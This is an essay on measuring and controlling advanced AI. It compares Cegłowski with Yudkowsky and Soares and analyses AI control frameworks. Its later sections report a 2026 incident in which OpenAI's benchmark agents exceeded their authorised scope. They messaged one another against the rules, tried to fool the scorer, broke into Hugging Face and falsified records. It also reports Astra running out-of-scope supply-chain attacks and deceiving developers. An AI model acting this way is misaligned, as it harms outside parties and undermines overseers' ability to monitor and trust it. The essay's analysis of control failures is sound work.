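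Other critics doubt that the ten abilities cover what matters. A chatbot may change a document as instructed and then, when the user asks for its opinion, call the change a terrible idea. A sensible assistant would have said so before making the change, but the table has no obvious place to mark the chatbot down for this. The theory behind the table also comes from studies of people, in whom the abilities tend to go together. A child who can do calculus can almost certainly remember yesterday's lesson, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The ten scores are therefore more informative about a machine than their sum, and Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend reporting them.

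### Measurement above the human level

A system that outdoes every well-educated adult can't score more than 100% on this scale. ARC-AGI-3 also gives little credit for beating the human baseline. A measure of superintelligence has to replace the human reference, and several partial substitutes exist.

Chess players solved the problem by comparing players with each other. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player who is d points ahead is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Programs can play each other, so their ratings can keep rising after humans can no longer beat them, and nobody needs to understand the moves. The method could work for any contest with a clear winner, such as attacking and defending a computer network. It would not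 rank systems at running a hospital, and a chess rating measures only skill at chess.

Unsolved problems provide a different kind of evidence. A system that proves a theorem mathematicians have failed to prove has done something no person had done, and people or a proof-checking program can confirm it. OpenAI claims several such results for its recent models. But unsolved problems don't form a scale, so a count of solutions is difficult to interpret. Brilliant people have failed to solve some of them for a century, and hardly anyone has tried others. The problems also come from the few fields in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

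The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each system's success rate against task length. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. It corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

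Hours mean something outside the test, and in principle they have no upper limit. In practice, METR needs tasks long enough that the system fails, and people who can complete them. Timing a month-long task means paying an expert for a month, and a task that nobody can do has no human completion time. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a safety rule required extra precautions for systems that could do a week of skilled work unaided, METR could not yet reliably identify those systems.

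## Opposite conclusions from the alchemy comparison: Cegłowski, and Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2016 the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski compared our understanding of the mind with alchemy and concluded that people should stop worrying about superintelligence. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compared AI companies with alchemists and concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, originally to build one himself, and Soares is its president. Their main disagreement with Cegłowski is about whether people can build something they don't understand.

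### Cegłowski's case against worrying

Cegłowski's Idle Words talk was mostly a reply to Bostrom. He raised little objection to several of Bostrom's premises, including that minds arise from ordinary matter, that intelligence isn't limited to the human level, and that computers can become much faster. He objected to the next steps, in which an intelligence explosion produces a machine that gets whatever it wants from people.

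Cegłowski's first objection was to "wooly definitions". People use "general intelligence" to mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, insight into human behaviour, skill with language, or accurate prediction. He argued that we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether it is a quantity anyone can maximise. The human level of intelligence might be a trade-off, and a much cleverer being might be crippled by despair.

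This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about superintelligence, including reassuring ones. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* supports this by arguing that excellent results on one kind of task don't show that a system has broad abilities, and that strange mistakes don't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

Cegłowski also questioned whether intelligence would give a machine power over people. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed in the 1930s to get rid of emus that were troubling farmers. He thought a machine on a server might be just as helpless with us. His examples show that the more intelligent side can lose a particular contest. But most owners do get their cats to the vet, and when Australia paid local hunters a bounty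 in 1934, they killed some 57,000 emus in six months.

Much of the talk makes fun of believers. Cegłowski compared them to people in funny robes waiting for a UFO, called their belief "a form of religion" and counted four kinds of immortality that it offers. He defended this as taking the "outside view", arguing that when an argument seems irrefutable but leads to a bizarre conclusion, listeners may do well to distrust their own judgement of it. This is sensible advice for someone who can't check the argument, but how believers behave is no evidence either way about what machines can do, just as Isaac Newton's years of work on alchemy and biblical prophecy didn't make him wrong about gravity.

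### What the alchemists lacked

Cegłowski compared our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy, partly as a compliment. Alchemists kept laboratory notebooks, used some modern experimental techniques and correctly believed that matter consists of tiny particles that can recombine. But some of their clues were misleading. They made mercury central to their theories because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature, although it isn't very interesting chemically.

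In his account, they lacked instruments precise enough to discover mass balance, the rule that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients. The rule is hard to notice when some products are gases, because material seems to vanish if the gas escapes. In the eighteenth century Antoine Lavoisier heated mercury in a closed vessel of air for twelve days, until a red powder formed on it. When he heated 45 grains of the powder more strongly, he got back 41.5 grains of mercury and a gas, now called oxygen, which accounted for the missing 3.5 grains.

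Better scales alone would not have been enough. In the seventeenth century the alchemist Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a five-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and watered it for five years. The tree then weighed about 169 pounds and the soil had lost about two ounces, so he concluded that the wood had come from water. He had weighed the tree and the soil carefully but had not considered the air, from which plants take carbon dioxide. He had described this gas as a product of burning charcoal, but he didn't connect it with the tree. People who study minds could make a similar mistake even with very precise test scores.

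Cegłowski concluded that people should attend to the harms of existing systems, such as surveillance, the use of machine learning to exploit people, and careless designs that make automated decisions unjust. He quoted John Rich's remark that many of us will die of cholera if everybody contemplates the infinite and nobody fixes the drains. The history of drains is also evidence against the view that control must wait for theory. London's engineers built the city's main sewers in the 1860s, when many authorities still blamed disease on foul air, and the sewers helped to end cholera there.

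Scott Alexander, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Astral Codex Ten, objects to the claim that "the real danger" is something other than superintelligence. Both dangers can be real, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other. Cegłowski could reply that time and money are limited. But to set priorities he would need to estimate how likely the larger danger is, and the vagueness of a word isn't a reason for a low estimate.

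### Yudkowsky and Soares's case against building

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using techniques and an understanding "remotely like" today's (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). They describe a superintelligence as a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and, at an advanced stage, is smarter than humanity collectively. Their thesis allows that people who understood much more might be able to build one safely.

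Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted" because nobody writes their rules or can read them from the weights. They also expect training to produce something like wants, in the mundane sense that a chess program wants to win when it protects its queen because doing so helps it win. But they doubt that developers can choose what a very capable system wants. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Similarly, a network that developers reward for being helpful may come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

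The tenth chapter compares the problem with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Engineers often can't repair a space probe after launch, a nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond, and a computer's defences must withstand an intelligent opponent looking for a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would present all these difficulties at once.

The eleventh chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", considers whether AI companies are ready for the difficulties of controlling superintelligence. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that the optimists sound less like engineers who respect the problem than like "the alchemists of old" proclaiming grand principles about turning lead into gold. In a review of the book, Adler writes that rocket engineers can calculate a course to an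 unfamiliar planet, but AI companies have no comparable method for aiming a system at a particular goal. Another difference Adler gives is that people can pay for another space mission if one fails.

According to *Resources for Chapter 11*, an online supplement, the chapter also covers two possible remedies, interpretability research and getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that being able to see a fault does not mean being able to fix it, and that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust.

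Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have the alchemists wrong. Real alchemical texts of the period are very specific about procedures, and Newton wrote about alchemy in much the same tone as he wrote about physics. She and Cegłowski are right about the history, but this does little to weaken the comparison, because careful records of earlier mixtures don't enable anyone to calculate what an untried one will do.

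Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. Collier reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Alexander explains that they would also ban research into cheaper ways of training AI and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres of states that refused to comply. They expect that the halt would need to last for decades.

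### Prediction and steering

Cegłowski's complaint about definitions could also be made against this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement. They define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. They compare it to an engine, since rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles all convert some other form of energy into motion, despite having almost nothing in common inside.

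Predictions can be scored in a fairly objective way. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue, and its score is the probability it gave to the true outcome. If it says 80%, it expects to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, apparently by mistake.) If it says 100%, it expects to score 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Scoring by the natural logarithm of the probability instead rewards the forecaster for reporting what it believes. It then expects to score −0.50 by saying 80% and −0.93 by saying 99%, and a single wrong answer at 100% scores negative infinity. The language-model loss in the scaling laws is this logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

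Steering has no such common standard, because systems can steer towards different outcomes. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled and make similar forecasts while trying to defeat each other. As training makes a system more capable, its predictions should become more accurate, but nothing similar moves its goals towards what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares also know of no simple, cheat-proof score for how closely a system's goals match ours.

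To support this separation, they cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it had probabilities for what might happen and a utility, or numerical value, for each outcome. The utilities can be anything. But the theorem doesn't show that a trained network will meet the conditions, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind meets them perfectly.

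Their definition therefore supports one step of the case, that a system can become more capable without acquiring better goals. They could make this point without the word "intelligence". The definition does not show that training gives systems goals very unlike ours, or that such a system could defeat humanity. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of relying on thought experiments, unexamined premises and linguistic sleight of hand. The last charge would be fair if someone argued from the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard superbly, to a machine that steers everything superbly, without giving evidence for such a machine.

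### The point where the arguments part

| Step | Cegłowski | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody understands minds. | Nobody understands trained networks or knows how to give them chosen goals. |
| 2 | AI researchers succeed by feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks. | AI researchers keep making networks more capable without understanding them. |
| 3 | Such networks won't rapidly improve themselves into a superintelligence. | Work of this kind will eventually produce a superintelligence. |
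| 4 | The serious dangers come from how people use existing AI. | The superintelligence will have goals nobody chose, and people won't get a second chance to correct it. |
| 5 | People should deal with those dangers and stop worrying about superintelligence. | Nobody should build a superintelligence. |

The two arguments are compatible in their first two steps and differ at the third. Cegłowski doesn't explicitly say that people must understand a superintelligence before they can build one, but his argument depends on something like this premise, because researchers' ignorance isn't reassuring if they might build one by trial and error. Another of his arguments supports Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubted that people who can't make a secure webcam could give a machine a flawless moral code that would survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares share this doubt and treat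 it as a reason to stop.

Alchemy provides evidence for both views. Johann Böttger, whom Augustus the Strong of Saxony imprisoned in the hope of getting gold, worked without modern chemistry and still helped discover how to make European porcelain. But no amount of trial and error in a furnace could have turned lead into gold. Chemical reactions release or absorb a few electronvolts per atom, whereas changing an atom's nucleus typically takes millions.

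Nobody has found a comparable barrier between present AI systems and superintelligence. Dreyfus thought he had found one in 1965, but computers later did most of what he thought they couldn't. Natural selection also produced human minds without any understanding being involved. This makes it plausible that people could build a superintelligence before they understood it, but doesn't prove they will, because evolution took billions of years and present methods might still reach a limit.

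### Igniting the atmosphere

Cegłowski opened his talk with a danger that people investigated in time. When American physicists were developing the atomic bomb, one of them asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. If enough of this energy heated the surrounding nitrogen, the reaction could spread. Cegłowski dates the question to 1945, but Edward Teller raised it in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon found that such a fire was very unlikely.

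Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can't spread if the losses are greater. They found that the losses were always greater, although the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the bombs under consideration could reach.

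Cegłowski said the physicists were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. That is true, but the physicists didn't have a complete theory of the nucleus, or even good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Instead, they made what they called extravagant assumptions about how reactive nitrogen might be and showed that the reaction would still die out. An upper limit can be enough to conclude that something is safe, even without an exact answer. They also wrote that the subject needed further work.

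Such calculations can still leave out something important. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release energy equivalent to about six million tons of TNT. It released fifteen million, largely because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout harmed people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

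For superintelligence, nobody knows how to set a comparable upper limit. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to calculate how often a weaker AI system could successfully supervise a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to measure performance in four games, including a debate and detecting hidden flaws in programs. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, they estimated success rates between about 9% and 52%, depending on the game. These measurements are useful, but the conclusion depends on how well simple games represent real supervision, whereas the physicists could rely on energy balance in any patch of air.

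Suppose somebody had discovered how to build an atomic bomb in 1890, before anyone knew that atoms had nuclei, and had worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. Testing smaller bombs would have given little reassurance if the air caught fire only above some unknown temperature. The sensible course would have been to delay the large test and study nitrogen in small quantities. But if many people would have died because of the delay, or if the worry had come only from a bad dream, people might reasonably have gone ahead.

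When nobody can make the calculation, the answer depends on how plausible the danger is, whether small experiments can reveal it, and how much people would lose by waiting. Alexander points out that people don't usually change everything in response to every unproven catastrophe, such as the end of bees or of human fertility. He thinks this habit has prevented many harmful overreactions, but it also left people unprepared for COVID. The lack of a calculation is a reason to want better evidence before taking an irreversible step. It doesn't justify Cegłowski's confidence that the danger is imaginary or Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that it is nearly certain.

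### Rules for alchemists

Rulers also had to decide what to do about alchemists long before anyone knew whether alchemy could work. In 1404 the English Parliament made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver, meaning to produce more of the metal than one started with. The members had no theory of metals, but they could understand the offence without one. They probably feared counterfeit coins, and perhaps also a subject rich enough to threaten the king.

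The law shows that people can ban an activity by its intended result without knowing whether that result is possible. It is weaker evidence that such a ban would work, since nobody could have succeeded. From the 1440s, Henry VI, who was short of money, gave several alchemists licences to attempt transmutation. Robert Boyle, who thought transmutation possible, helped get the law repealed in 1689. Parliament then required that gold and silver extracted by alchemy go to the Mint in the Tower of London. Rulers evidently found it hard to give up a technology that might enrich them, and Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty faces the same difficulty.

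People could also address many of the workshop's dangers. In *The Secrets of Alchemy* (2013), the historian Lawrence Principe describes how alchemists sealed their materials in a glass vessel and heated it for weeks in the hope of making the philosophers' stone. These vessels often exploded, and alchemists could learn to stand back from experience alone. In 1473 the physician Ulrich Ellenbog warned goldsmiths in Augsburg about poisonous metal fumes and advised them to work with the windows open. In 1665 the authorities at Idrija, in present-day Slovenia, limited work in the mercury mine to six hours a day, although nobody there knew what mercury does inside a cell.

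But nobody could have prepared for the main danger of success. As Cegłowski points out, gold made from other metals tends to be radioactive, and the same knowledge of the nucleus led to bombs. An intelligent alchemist could have predicted that cheap gold would ruin the currency, but not that making it could cause radiation sickness, which nobody connected with metals until after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Even then, factories let workers lick brushes dipped in radium paint. Rules based on familiar dangers are worth having, but they may not cover what is new about the thing being made.

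### Objections to Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence can refute. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. They accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But a theory of how training shapes goals should also make predictions about present systems, and they find no testable ones.

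Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in their supplement, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say such cases look like the result of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings, and that most chatbots behave well almost all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this good behaviour because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague of bringing in biscuits as part of a poisoning plot.

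In a point-by-point reply, a forum user, S.K., argued that some behaviour does seem alien, such as the language model GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway. S.K. also argued that no present system could survive without people, so a system with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking them. This is a fair explanation of good behaviour, but it partly concedes the charge, because we then can't use present good behaviour to tell a friendly system from a hostile one that is waiting.

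The charge therefore succeeds against the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but less well against the more modest claim that developers can't reliably choose a system's goals. Researchers can test the more modest claim by checking whether training that removes a fault in one setting also removes it in others, or whether a system behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Barnett and colleagues wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, so their reassuring account of current systems now needs some qualification.

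Barnett and colleagues also criticise the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can alter a brain only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so they compare it to a child's upbringing, whose effects are easier to predict. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution to inspect the results. These differences are real, but classifiers trained by gradient descent have learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, so adjusting the weights directly doesn't guarantee the intended result.

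The largest dispute is about whether people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, but that the methods must then work on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They argue that Microsoft can resist control in some ways but still can't conquer the world, and that AI systems may spend years in a similar position while people find and correct their faults. They point out that this kind of correction made language models much easier to direct between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

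Collier thinks the one-try argument depends on a fast takeoff (a sudden rise from below human ability to far above it), which the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky once expected AI systems to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but they have spent years in between. He told Collier that his argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. In the supplement, he and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

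Yudkowsky has a point. Good behaviour in a junior post is imperfect evidence of how an employee would behave once they could get away with theft, even if the promotion took thirty years. But employers learn a lot from petty thefts, and slow progress gives them time to improve the locks. Without a sudden jump, the argument still shows that the final step would be dangerous, but not that people would be unprepared for it.

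Kraus regards three questions as open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, whether one with bad goals would defeat us, and what will happen before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their answers with a story about an AI called Sable. It can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government meaningfully regulates it. Kraus finds this implausible and suggests that cheaper AI systems could monitor a system like Sable for malice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody knows how to keep the monitors on our side, and that people respond badly to shocks. Alexander notes that the story relies on an invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much more capable.

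*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects a probability above 98%. That seems to fit the evidence better. But Yudkowsky and Soares may not need such a high figure. S.K. argues that even a 20% chance of extinction would be a good reason not to build the machine. With a lower figure, the case for a treaty would also depend on whether governments could enforce it, what its drawbacks would be and whether a milder measure would reduce the risk enough.

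### Waiting for a design

LeCun thinks people can't usefully work on controlling a superintelligence until they have some idea of its design. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just resigned from OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding safety measures for airliners that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Decades of careful engineering made such aircraft very safe. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a similar view in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he says he will start to worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks when somebody convinces him that people are close to cloning dinosaurs.

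LeCun is right about some questions. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up in the air. Engineers repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a tank of water until it cracked, and found that metal fatigue was responsible. Nobody could have specified the remedy in 1925. But by 1919 governments had agreed that international flights needed licensed pilots and certified aircraft, and those rules didn't depend on the type of engine. Before knowing how an AI system will work, an operator can likewise decide who may authorise its actions and how to withdraw that permission.

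The history of flight is also reassuring mainly because the failures were limited. After the Comet crashes, airlines could ground the remaining aircraft and manufacturers could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this would be possible with a superintelligence. If they are right about even some failures, people would have to do part of the work before running the first dangerous machine.

People who wait for a design must also recognise it when it appears. In September 2026 LeCun still held that large language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He may be right, but if he is wrong, the design he is waiting for already exists in an early form. Newport argued that superintelligence was distant partly because coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, but they can now produce more than that.

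### Cegłowski's claims about AI since 2016

Cegłowski based part of his case on "actual AI", and several of his claims have held up. He said its successes came more from pouring enormous amounts of data into relatively simple networks than from radical new algorithms. Developers have since made important improvements to their algorithms, but the growth of data and computing power has remained central. He also said trained networks were fairly opaque, and they still are. He was right to expect serious harm from people who use AI to deceive or monitor others.

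Cegłowski was partly right about data. He feared that companies would fill homes with microphones to collect data for their neural networks. Smart speakers did become common, but developers trained the most important language models largely on text from the internet, and disputes over data have been as much about copyright as about eavesdropping.

His claim about self-improvement has held up less well. He said that a trained network had no part that could be repeatedly adjusted to make it "better", short of retraining it on more data. Developers still generally improve a network by training it further, but they now also get better results by letting a model reason for longer, and AI systems help write the software used to build their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This is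 the company's own figure, and people still supervised the work, so it falls well short of Bostrom's runaway process.

Like Dreyfus, Cegłowski expected that an AI would need a childhood, perhaps lasting decades, but language models were developed without one. He called the study of AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", which was nearly true of superintelligence in 2016 and still is. But researchers can now test whether existing systems cheat, tamper with their rewards or resist shutdown.

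The claim that has failed most clearly is that an AI would begin as a program on a server, able to act only by talking to people. Companies now give AI agents passwords, internet access and the ability to run programs, because agents that can act for themselves are more useful.

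## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: a control failure without superintelligence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents, without being told to, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The agents were not superintelligent in Good's or Bostrom's sense. They got stuck on many of the test's tasks and spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. People still had good reason to ask whether the agents were under control, and they could answer that question without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

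### What the agents did

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published in August 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's investigation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing and could remove confidential details from their report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and their counts are therefore approximate.

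The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on separate virtual computers and did not permit them to use the internet or communicate with each other. It also left out many of the safeguards in its public products, to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

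Agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and METR estimates that one agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Within hours they could produce the flags by cheating. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended weakness, so hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents were taking part by that afternoon, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

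Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' motive. OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a main cause, although it also found that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flags. The attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they got the flags.

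All these accounts of motive depend on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. This text is useful evidence, but it may leave out some of what determined an agent's actions. The records of the actions were not entirely reliable either, since METR found that an agent had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small trials, and in their reasoning, the agents mentioned fooling the scoring program, not people. But people rely on the same records, and METR could not rule out larger falsifications that it had missed.

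### Authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions it is permitted to take and systems it is permitted to use for a task. We can judge whether OpenAI's agents were under control by comparing this scope with what they did.

| What OpenAI permitted | What some agents did |
|---|---|
| Working alone | Exchanged messages and shared out work |
| Working without the internet | Gained internet access |
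| Attacking the program named in the task | Attacked Hugging Face |
| Using a virtual computer inside OpenAI | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster |

The agents went outside their scope on every line of the table, and none of the comparisons involves a measure of intelligence. The same kind of comparison could show that a very simple program was out of control. In 1988 a student lost control of a short program that nobody thought was intelligent, after he released it and it copied itself to thousands of computers and slowed many of them to a halt.

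Some agents also compared the attack with their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and another that it was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents METR looked at, all of which had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, quickly joined it. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted the word "GO". Anyone who uses authorised scope as a test of control must therefore know who can give permission, and in this case only Hugging Face could have permitted a break-in to its own computers.

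Control also includes the ability to stop a system. OpenAI never lost this ability, but it noticed the problem late, and the agents were outside their limits for well over a week. OpenAI's security staff responded to an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then stopped the remaining test runs and locked away the main model's weights.

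People want more from control than an agent that stays within its scope. An agent with permission to edit a company's payroll could pay everyone twice without exceeding that permission. Instructions also leave some permissions unclear. Someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight probably hasn't considered whether it may open a bank account to get a discount. Some cases will be borderline, but the attack on Hugging Face was clearly out of scope.

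### Attacks in simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July. It was testing models in simulated company networks and had given them live internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems, and staff found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. They identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

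AISI then tested models for this kind of behaviour in a simulation that could not affect real systems. It measured how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people use, on targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by Astra, so the 29.2% rate does not apply to the version the public uses.

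Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who got the same reply might reasonably think they had some freedom, but hardly enough to invent false identities and deceive software developers, as Astra did. AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope, so unclear instructions cannot explain every case.

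The main uncertainty is whether the models recognised that they were in a simulation. A model that did might attack more freely because no real person would suffer, or less freely because someone was probably watching. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI reported the opposite trend. In its own tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. Both findings could be true, partly because ordinary programming offers fewer occasions for an attack. A model that attempts fewer attacks can also complete more attacks overall if it succeeds more often. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 50% of runs and succeeded in 12.5% of those, while Astra attempted one in 40% and succeeded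 in 73% of those. Sol would complete an attack in 6.25% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra engaged more often in several kinds of forbidden activity, not just in completed attacks.

### Control as getting what people want

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. They care less about whether people can direct a machine than whether they can do what they want. They give the example of a farmer who has an excellent harvest but will still go hungry if he can't cook.

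According to Chin and colleagues, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, or "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

We can apply this to OpenAI, whose goal was presumably to measure its models' hacking ability without harming anyone. It had no trouble setting that goal, but its sensing failed because the monitors it used for other work were not running on this evaluation. It also had too little capacity to deal with the agents. After they overloaded a shared service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed their access, but by 8 July they had found another way to use it. The agents' goal of getting a passing score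 also did not fit OpenAI's goal of an honest measurement. OpenAI could have looked for all three faults without knowing how intelligent the agents were.

Chin and colleagues conclude that AI systems far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. For example, Hugging Face lost control of some servers but not of its business.

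However, Chin and colleagues' definition is so broad that it includes many failures that don't involve a machine exceeding its limits. A farmer who regularly loses crops to hail lacks control in this sense, because he doesn't reliably achieve a plausible goal. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses of control have long existed. The definition could also count a company as in control if its agents reliably got it what it wanted by robbing somebody else. One could answer that the victim would have lost control, but then an investigator has to decide whose goals to consider. Asking whether the agents exceeded their authorised scope identifies what they did wrong more directly, though it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI failed to prevent it.

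### Control as a limit on power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors thousands of years ago, but tools and institutions have given them far more power. Similarly, a very able AI system need not be powerful if people restrict what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They also expected organisations to give AI systems important work only after the systems had proved reliable at less important work.

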